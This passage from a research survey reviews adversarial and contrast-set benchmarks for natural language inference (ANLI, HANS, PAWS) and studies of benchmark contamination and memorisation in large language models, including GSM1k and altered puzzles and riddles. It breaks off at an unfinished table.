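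A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and wrote a hypothesis to match. The worker then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why the hypothesis deserved the target label and what might have confused the model. At least two other people then checked the label.

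In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral". The worker guessed that the word "believed" made the statement seem uncertain.

Nie and colleagues collected examples in three rounds. The first round targeted a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second, they switched to RoBERTa and added the first round's examples and a fact-checking dataset to its training data. For the third, they added the second round's examples and drew passages from news, fiction and other sources as well as Wikipedia. Workers got the model to make a confirmed error in 18 per cent of attempts in the first round and in 8 to 9 per cent in the later two.

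The test sets contain only confirmed errors, but the training data also include attempts that failed to fool the model. The researchers reserved some workers for the test sets to stop models from benefiting from a particular writer's habits. The finished dataset has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples.

Having other people check the examples did not remove every problem. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, cite a passage about a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film it remade, both called *Toolbox Murders*. The dataset labels as entailed the hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019 but no longer is.

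Training on ANLI helped, though mostly on the rounds that a model had trained on. Guessing would score about 33 per cent on each round:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, with round 1 added | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, with rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, with all three rounds added | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
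| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, with all three rounds and the fact-checking data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Adding the first round's examples to BERT's training data raised its score on that round by 44 points, but its score on the third round by only half a point. The 44-point gain exaggerates the improvement, because the first round's test set contains only examples that this BERT model got wrong, so its original score was zero by design. RoBERTa scored 47.6 on the same test set without any ANLI training.

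### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a different way to repair a test set. The experts who built a dataset make small edits to some of its test examples, usually changing the correct answer. Most of the wording stays the same, so any cue in the original is usually still there but now points to the wrong answer.

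One dataset has questions about the order of events. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", her selection came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. In another dataset, a statement about school uniforms opposes the claim that pupils should wear them. If the claim is changed to say that schools should ban uniforms, the same statement supports it.

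This is nearly the opposite of AddSent, which changes the text but keeps the answer. It is closer to Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, in which negating the claim made the other warrant correct.

A model is consistent on a contrast set, a group of edited versions of one original example, only if it gets every version right. If a model gets each version right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get a whole set of four right only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

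Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including reading comprehension, film reviews and questions about pairs of images. For many of them, about a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 examples. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on these sets than on the original tests, even though nobody had chosen the edits to make models fail.

As with other challenge sets, a high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues also chose not to provide similar examples for training, since these could give models new patterns to exploit. Retraining BiDAF on AddSent illustrates that risk.

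### Are such tests tied to the models of their time?

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process because, they argued, examples written against a particular model reflect that model's peculiarities instead of the task as a whole. Writers could try a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena were worth covering, but they could not watch its answers while writing the set.

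ANLI's results give this objection some support. After training on all three rounds, BERT did about as well as RoBERTa on the second and third, although RoBERTa was about five points better on MNLI. Workers had written those two rounds to fool RoBERTa, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

The kinds of reasoning the examples required also changed with the target model. An expert hired by Williams and colleagues labelled the reasoning in ANLI's 3,200 development examples. Numerical reasoning mattered in 40.8 per cent of the first round's examples but only 20.3 per cent of the third's. One explanation is that the later models had learned from the earlier numerical examples, so workers had to find other weaknesses. The wider range of passages in the third round may also have contributed.

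In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The models still scored only about 20 per cent on the test sets written against them, well below chance. If each error had been peculiar to one copy, the others should have got many of those examples right. Nie and colleagues concluded that workers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

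BERT's scores suggest that the weaknesses extended beyond RoBERTa. Trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scored below chance on the second and third rounds too, although nobody had written those examples to fool it. But BERT and RoBERTa are closely related and had learned inference from the same two datasets, so their shared failures are weaker evidence about models that learned the task in some other way.

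## How do large language models score on the original tests?

The failures described so far came mostly from models fine-tuned on datasets such as MNLI and SQuAD. Since 2022, researchers have given the same challenge sets to much larger models, usually by prompting. The larger models mostly do better, but how much better varies a lot by test.

Studies often report how far a model's score falls between an ordinary test and the matching challenge set. A small drop doesn't always mean a high score on the challenge set, because a model that does only moderately well on the ordinary test has fewer points to lose.

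### HANS

Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, tested it on HANS, where guessing scores 50 per cent. It scored 51.6 per cent without examples, 60.0 with one example and 73.2 with several. The much smaller GPT-2 never scored much above chance.

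Part of the larger model's initial failure had little to do with grammar. The prompt asked for "True" or "False", but without examples the model assigned those two words a combined average of only 70 per cent of its probability, and it strongly favoured one of them. Two examples raised the combined figure to 100 per cent and reduced the preference.

The labels of the examples also affected accuracy, which was 70.2 per cent with two examples but 73.0 when both were cases of entailment. Using more examples and adjusting the probability required for an answer raised it to 78.6. The same model can therefore get quite different HANS scores depending on how researchers prompt it and read its answers.

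Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, tested a version of GPT-3.5 with 16 examples from MNLI in the prompt. They compared it with the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |

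GPT-3.5 had by far the smallest drop from MNLI to HANS, but RoBERTa still scored higher on both tests. The drop is also a crude measure, because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so chance accuracy is higher on HANS. GPT-3.5 was 44 points above chance on MNLI but only 25 above chance on HANS.

Its HANS score also hides large differences between the three heuristics. The table compares GPT-3.5 with the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019, in per cent:

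| Heuristic | GPT-3.5, entailed pairs | GPT-3.5, non-entailed pairs | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 98 | 16 |

GPT-3.5 handled rearranged words well, but it accepted more than half of the constituent pairs it should have rejected, such as those that take a clause out of an "if" sentence. Si and colleagues thought this bias most likely came from pretraining, but they did not investigate it.

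The next year, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six types of HANS pair. For each type, they used 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs. These are the accuracies without examples in the prompt:

| Type of pair | A pair that is not entailed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The managers were advised by the athlete. / The managers advised the athlete. | 100 | 100 |
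| Relative clause, words rearranged | The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists. / The manager saw the actors. | 90 | 98 |
| Relative clause, words in sequence | The artists that supported the senators shouted. / The senators shouted. | 91 | 95 |
| Preposition | The managers next to the professors performed. / The professors performed. | 89 | 96 |
| Adverb | Hopefully the presidents introduced the doctors. / The presidents introduced the doctors. | 57 | 85 |
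| Clause after a verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. / The tourists shouted. | 59 | 58 |

Passives had defeated all 100 copies of BERT, but GPT-4 got them all right.

GPT-4 was weak on sentences with a clause after the verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but the same sentence with "believed" doesn't. GPT-4's average accuracy was 58 per cent, with an 84-point gap between the two labels, so it got about 100 per cent of one label right and 16 per cent of the other. It almost always gave the same answer, whichever verb the sentence contained.

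*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions, on five inference datasets, including HANS. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with one. Accuracy levelled off at about ten examples.

Larger models did clearly better, and the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 generally did best in its family. Madaan and colleagues also trained two smaller models of the same design and tested them at intervals during training, with four examples in the prompt. The one with 8 billion weights never scored above chance on HANS, even after training on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

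*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 82 per cent on HANS and 91 per cent on MNLI when given no examples. Its HANS score is above the 76 per cent that crowdworkers averaged in 2019, but well below the three linguists' 97 per cent.

Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, as text, raised GPT-4o's HANS score by five points to 87 per cent but lowered its MNLI score to 75. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model more likely to reject a hypothesis. This helped on HANS, where many wrong hypotheses closely resemble their premises. The higher HANS score is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o became better at inference.

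GPT-4 scored at least 95 per cent on four of the six types in HANS in 2023, so those parts of the test leave little room for improvement. GPT-4o's overall score was well below perfect, though newer models may have done better. AI companies rarely publish scores on inference tests. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-3's was the only paper introducing a large language model that had included one.

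### PAWS

PAWS pairs use nearly the same words in a different order, and the model has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Si and colleagues gave several versions of GPT-3 examples from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the dataset on which they had fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa:

| Model | Training or prompt | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 89.0 | 39.5 |
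| GPT-3.5 | 16 examples | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 examples | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| An earlier GPT-3 model, 175 billion weights | 16 examples | 72.4 | 42.4 |
| A smaller GPT-3 model, 6.7 billion weights | 16 examples | 40.1 | 32.1 |

GPT-3.5 did much better than the fine-tuned models on PAWS, although it did worse on ordinary Quora questions. Its PAWS score of 73.7 per cent may be less impressive than it looks if Si and colleagues used the part of PAWS drawn from Quora. About 69 per cent of the pairs in that part are not paraphrases, so a model could score nearly as well by labelling every pair as not a paraphrase. GPT-3.5's score of 80.5 per cent when given four examples is harder to explain this way.

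By 2024, rearranged words no longer seemed to lower the scores of any Llama 3 model that Meta tested. Meta compared QQP and PAWS scores for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, both as base models and after further training to follow instructions. The comparison measured the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't show that the models got nearly every PAWS pair right.

### Adversarial SQuAD

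Meta tested Llama 3 on ordinary SQuAD and on two adversarial sets, Jia and Liang's adversarial SQuAD questions and Dynabench SQuAD. Both the base and the further-trained models scored substantially lower on the adversarial questions than on ordinary SQuAD.

Meta plotted the two adversarial sets together and drew one conclusion about both, so that conclusion is weaker evidence about added sentences than a separate result for Jia and Liang's set would be. Still, Jia and Liang created their distractors in 2017, before Llama existed, so nobody had chosen them to exploit its weaknesses.

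The drop in a model's score when distractors are added is more informative here than the score itself, because SQuAD's scoring favours fine-tuned models. In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 87.8 on ordinary SQuAD questions, compared with 94.9 for a fine-tuned T5 model. Fine-tuning teaches a model where SQuAD's annotators usually start and end an answer, while a prompted model has to infer this from a few examples. That disadvantage affects questions with and without distractors, so it doesn't readily explain a large drop.

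### ANLI

For ANLI, crowdworkers wrote inference problems to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. Early large models did little better than guessing. On the second round, where guessing scores about 33 per cent, GPT-3 scored between 33.9 and 35.4 per cent, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Megatron-Turing scored 36.6 per cent with no examples and 39.7 with one. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 51.4.

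By 2024, the larger base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did far better than fine-tuned BERT on the third and hardest round, but none scored above 70 per cent, even when given examples.

In November 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reported results for eight large language models, averaged over all three rounds. Each model was instructed to answer with one word and was given no examples. The RoBERTa model in the table had been fine-tuned on ANLI and three other datasets.

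| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (a reasoning model) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ANLI | – | 56.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |

Six of the eight models beat RoBERTa without fine-tuning for the test. These averages can't be compared directly with the 2024 results, because they include the easier first two rounds. Grok's score also comes from a sample of only 400 items per task.

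The study reports the two OLMo models' scores by round, corrected for their tendency to favour particular answers. OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0 per cent on the first round, almost the same as RoBERTa's 73.8, but 56.8 on the third, compared with RoBERTa's 44.4. Workers had written the third round to fool RoBERTa, so the wider gap there is further evidence that such examples are especially hard for the models they target. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 3 32B's score on the third round rose to 60.8.

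Grok was the only model that did better on ANLI than on MNLI, possibly because many of MNLI's labels are open to dispute. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI examples that the largest Llama 3.1 model got "wrong" and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the same label as the model. A strong model may therefore have little left to gain on MNLI except by guessing which reading the annotators preferred.

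Models have more room to improve on ANLI, but perhaps less than the remaining 22 points, because some of its labels are also wrong or out of date, such as the one that depends on the age of a horror film.

### Contrast sets

Contrast sets contain small expert edits that usually change the correct answer. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on three of them, using examples from the original datasets in the prompt. They compared it with a different fine-tuned model for each dataset:

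| Dataset | Fine-tuned model, original / edited | GPT-3.5, original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | BERT: 93.8 / 84.2 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa: 86.1 / 71.1 | 85.5 / 80.0 |
| Questions that require tracking who or what a passage refers to (F1) | XLNet: 70.5 / 55.4 | 86.1 / 77.0 |

Here GPT-3.5 had a smaller drop and a higher score on the edited examples. The edits hardly affected its judgement of film reviews, so that set left little room for improvement even in 2022. GPT-3.5 still lost nine points on questions about who or what a passage refers to.

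These figures count each edited example separately. Gardner and colleagues' stricter consistency measure would give lower scores.

### How prompting avoids a shortcut, and how examples can bring it back

Fine-tuning on MNLI adjusts a model's weights to favor the overlap rule. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't train the model to rely on MNLI's patterns in the same way.

But comparing GPT-3.5 with BERT can't show that prompting made the difference, because GPT-3.5 is also much larger and had far more pretraining. Prompting alone wasn't enough, since the earlier 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 scored only 42.4 per cent on PAWS with the same 16 examples, barely better than fine-tuned BERT. Utama and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using one model, RoBERTa, throughout. Its HANS score fell when they fine-tuned it on a sample of MNLI.

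Prompted models can also use some of the cues that crowdworkers left in MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, OLMo 3 32B got about 56 per cent of MNLI's labels right when it saw only the hypothesis. In 2018, a simple classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 54 per cent. The other five models with comparable results did worse than OLMo, but all beat chance. The models may have learned during pretraining that a sentence containing "never" or "nobody" often contradicts the one before it, or seen examples like MNLI's.

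Worked examples in a prompt are another possible source of shortcuts, because they act somewhat like a very small training set. Smith and colleagues tested this by controlling which HANS constructions appeared in the examples. When the examples could include the same construction as the question, accuracy rose with the number of examples. When that construction was excluded, examples beyond the first two generally lowered accuracy, except in the largest and most thoroughly trained model. The models were therefore learning about particular constructions from the examples, as well as learning what the task was.

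The same thing may have happened with PAWS. When Si and colleagues increased the number of Quora examples from 4 to 16, GPT-3.5's score on ordinary Quora questions rose by 5 points, while its PAWS score fell by 7. A random set of 16 Quora examples would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a pair that contradicts the overlap rule. Still, this was a single comparison, and different examples might have given another result.

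For each type of HANS pair, Wang and colleagues planted a false cue by giving the model eight examples of that type, all with the same label, and eight ordinary SNLI examples with the opposite label. A model that relied on this cue would give every pair of that type the same answer and score 50 per cent on a balanced test.

The cue mostly did not affect GPT-4, and the examples sometimes improved its accuracy. When all the preposition examples were "not entailed", GPT-4's accuracy on preposition pairs rose from 96 to 100 per cent, while GPT-3.5's fell from 89 to 85.

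Clauses after verbs were the exception. When all eight examples were "not entailed", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 58 to 51 per cent, and it gave nearly every pair the same answer. When all eight were "entailed", its accuracy rose to 67 per cent. This suggests that GPT-4 had already been rejecting these hypotheses too readily, even when the clause followed "knew". HANS was built to detect the opposite mistake. GPT-3.5's accuracy instead rose from 59 to 78 per cent with examples labelled "not entailed", as one would expect if it had been accepting too many hypotheses.

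## Do the higher scores come from having seen the tests?

GPT-4 got every passive pair from HANS right in 2023, four years after the test became public. Better language skills could explain that score, but so could three other things.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A model may score well because it has the general skill to work out who did what to whom, as the test's makers intended, or because it saw the test's sentences and labels in training and recalls them.

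A model can also learn a response to one type of trap without getting better at other inferences. After enough examples like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it may answer "not entailed" whenever two nouns change places. BERT seems to have done something like this when McCoy and colleagues retrained it on HANS's templates.

Finally, a prompted model without BERT's fine-tuning on MNLI may not follow the overlap rule, so a trap built to exploit that rule would not work. This would explain why the model avoids the wrong answer but not how it finds the right one, since a model with no preference for shared words and no grasp of grammar would score 50 per cent on HANS.

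The explanations make different predictions for copies of published items and for fresh items:

| Explanation | Exact copy | Copy altered so that the answer changes | Fresh item, same kind of trap | Fresh item, new kind of trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Memorised items | Right | Wrong, often with the old answer | No advantage | No advantage |
| Learned response to the trap | Right | Right if the trap remains, wrong if the edit removed it | Right | No advantage |
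| Absent cue | Not misled | Not misled | Not misled | Misled if the trap uses a cue the model did learn |

A high score on exact copies of test items can't show which explanation is right, because all four allow it. More than one can also be true of the same model. If a model has memorised an item it could have solved anyway, the memory adds nothing to its score.

One way to test the absent-cue explanation is to teach a large model the cue. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MNLI. They then trained it on machine-written pairs, chosen so that the hypothesis used only the premise's words exactly when the premise entailed it. The model's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero.

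A model much larger than BERT can therefore still learn the overlap rule from fine-tuning. But none of these examples contradicted the rule, while some in MNLI do. Machine-written pairs chosen at random did not consistently lower the HANS scores.

### What a search of the training data can find

Madaan and colleagues looked for memorised items directly. They had trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion weights, so they could search the training text for runs of eight tokens (8-grams) that also appeared in five inference tests. Each test item's contamination score was the share of its tokens that fell inside such a run. They set a threshold, removed every item above it and calculated

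estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on the remaining items

If a model did better on items it had seen, removing them would lower its accuracy, and the estimated gain would be positive.

The search found almost no HANS text. It flagged large parts of SNLI and MNLI, but the estimated gain was close to zero. Nearly every ANLI item contained at least one match, and the estimated gain rose sharply at the strictest threshold. Madaan and colleagues attributed this rise to how few items were left for comparison. They suspected that the matches came mostly from premises, which the dataset makers had taken from public texts. A model that has read a Wikipedia passage has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label.

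This is good evidence that memorised items did not inflate those two models' scores. But it covers only one company's training text, and the smaller model never scored above chance on HANS, so there was no high score on that test to explain.

Exact matching is also a poor way to find HANS material. Many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words, so a match would usually require the premise and hypothesis to appear side by side. The templates are public, so anyone can generate thousands of new pairs with different nouns and verbs. A model could learn the constructions from those pairs without seeing an 8-gram from the test.

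Developers acknowledge that training data can contain benchmark items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search of their training data for 8-grams from benchmarks. The search found matches in at most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any part of the data, but the paper notes that this method misses paraphrased or translated items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents an inexact search tool, lists 36 apparent cases of contamination that only the inexact search flagged.

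Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, estimated how much the usual methods miss. They searched part of the public training data for OLMo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

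They also tested whether training on duplicates of some test items raises scores on others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on new versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88. When they mixed the new versions into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for real data, three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after training on clean data.

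This looks like a learned response to a type of test, because OLMo 3's accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at 28 to 30 per cent. But its accuracy was already near chance on those puzzles, so they were a poor measure of wider improvement. In the programming experiment, rewritten MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, so the gains sometimes spread beyond the original benchmark. Even so, success on fresh items doesn't prove general skill if those items closely resemble a well-known test.

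### Scores that survive without nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis instead damaged test items and measured how much of each model's score remained. In the main experiment, they removed all the nouns, which would turn "Two dogs are running through a field" into "Two are running through a".

People find many such items difficult or impossible to label. A model that still does well might have memorised them. It might also be using cues that remain, such as the word "never" in a hypothesis.

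To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retained:

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_original − c)

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 33.3 per cent for three labels. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means a fall to chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8 per cent on the original items and retained 72 per cent of its above-chance score. Its accuracy without nouns was therefore about

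33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.5 per cent

The measured figure was 72.8, and the difference comes from rounding R. These are the shares that each model retained without nouns:

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a different version for each test) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
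| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (a reasoning model) | 43 | 38 |

Models that answered directly retained 36 to 72 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Damaged text pushed the large models towards a single answer, so most of their figures include a correction. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to at least 96 per cent of MNLI items. The researchers subtracted each label's average score across all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek retained 49 per cent on MNLI with this correction and 22 per cent without it. The researchers had no label scores for Mistral or Grok and so could not correct their results, which means Mistral's 36 per cent may be too low.

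Grok was the exception, retaining nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. That result comes from one model, a small sample and uncorrected answers, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Did exposure explain the difference?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that Qwen had memorised more of MNLI than of ANLI, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. When they hid a word and asked Qwen to supply it, Qwen was right 29 per cent of the time on MNLI and 27 to 34 per cent on the three rounds of ANLI. These figures exclude words that Qwen could copy from the other sentence in the pair, because such words had inflated the results of their first attempt.

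They also measured the probability the models assigned to the least likely tokens in each item, since training on a text tends to make even its unusual words more predictable. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI were the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B. An exact search of OLMo's training data was consistent with this, turning up premises from 72 per cent of first-round ANLI items, compared with 21 per cent for MNLI, but few of the longer hypotheses from either test. OLMo had apparently been trained on more of ANLI's source text, yet it retained less of its score on ANLI.

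A more direct comparison separated items whose premises appeared in that training data from the rest. Of 80 comparisons across four open models, 7 showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about 4. The search used training data for OLMo 2, the previous version, which was only a stand-in for what Qwen and Muse Glimmer were trained on. The search also found too few hypotheses to test whether memorising a complete item helps.

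Cues in the hypothesis explained the results better. The researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide MNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", lowered its score more on the easy items. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same reversal, but the commercially hosted models showed no consistent pattern on MNLI.

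### Fresh items with and without the cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items to rule out memorisation. They took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026 and excluded any that shared a run of 13 tokens with OLMo's training data. Two language models that were not being tested then wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one.

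This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the usual cues. The other 52 paired sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. Among the MNLI-style contradictions, 39 per cent contained a negation word, compared with none of the cue-free ones. These are the ranges across the models, in per cent:

| Words left in the item | Measure | MNLI-style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
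| All | Accuracy | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| All except nouns | Share retained | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | Share retained | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed, all eight large models retained more on the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained less on them. Memorisation can't explain either result, because the items were new. Grok also retained more on the MNLI-style items without nouns (50 per cent, compared with 42), so a reasoning model can use these cues too.

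The two sets may differ in other ways. For example, the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Usually only one volunteer checked each item, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. But length alone doesn't readily explain why the order reversed when the small grammatical words were removed.

The experiment shows that cues in a dataset can still account for much of a score, but it doesn't show that models fall for traps. When the nouns are removed, "never" may be the best evidence left, so guessing "contradiction" is sensible. HANS keeps the whole sentence and makes the cue point to the wrong answer. The cue-free items only remove the cues, and every model got at least 93 per cent of them right when no words were removed. The models can evidently make these inferences without the cues, but the study didn't test what they do when a cue conflicts with the meaning.

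A model can also score well without an intact passage because it already knows the answer. The same study used 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, each with evidence passages. Without the evidence, five models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier could not predict the answers to recent questions from their wording, so the models were most likely using their knowledge of biology.

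### A new copy of an arithmetic test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on it with their scores on 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 by selling them. The correct selling price is $44 per share.

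People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K examples with about the required number of steps. Others solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. The researchers also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. When people tried to pick the one new problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was no harder.

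Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But one model with a large drop assigned the text a relatively low probability, and the Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems without any noticeable benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a drop could also come from imperfect matching between the tests,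 and that scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

These results make it unlikely that the leading models of mid-2024 got their high GSM8K scores by memorising test items. The models could still be relying on a learned response to this type of problem, since the new problems were designed to resemble the old ones.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Altered copies of test questions are a stricter check for memorisation, because the remembered answer is wrong. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is easy, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving all the chameleons maroon.

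In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues made easy versions of 97 famous puzzles like this. GPT-4o solved 75.3 per cent of the originals and 19.6 per cent of the easy versions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 per cent. Some wrong answers reproduced the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly.

The researchers also retold 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons, for instance. The logic stayed the same, but the wording no longer resembled the famous version. These are the percentages correct for some of the models:

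| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model tested did better in the new setting, so at least some of the errors came from the puzzle's resemblance to the original rather than from its logic. The effect was smaller for o3 than for GPT-4o. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models solved almost all of 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 altered versions, where they often repeated the original solutions.

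*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine newer models on 30 riddles and on altered versions that need no trick. One of the originals asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, the second "Sunday" becomes "Monday". The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, averaging 80.5 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent on the originals.

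The researchers also measured memory by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows five of the nine models, in per cent:

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
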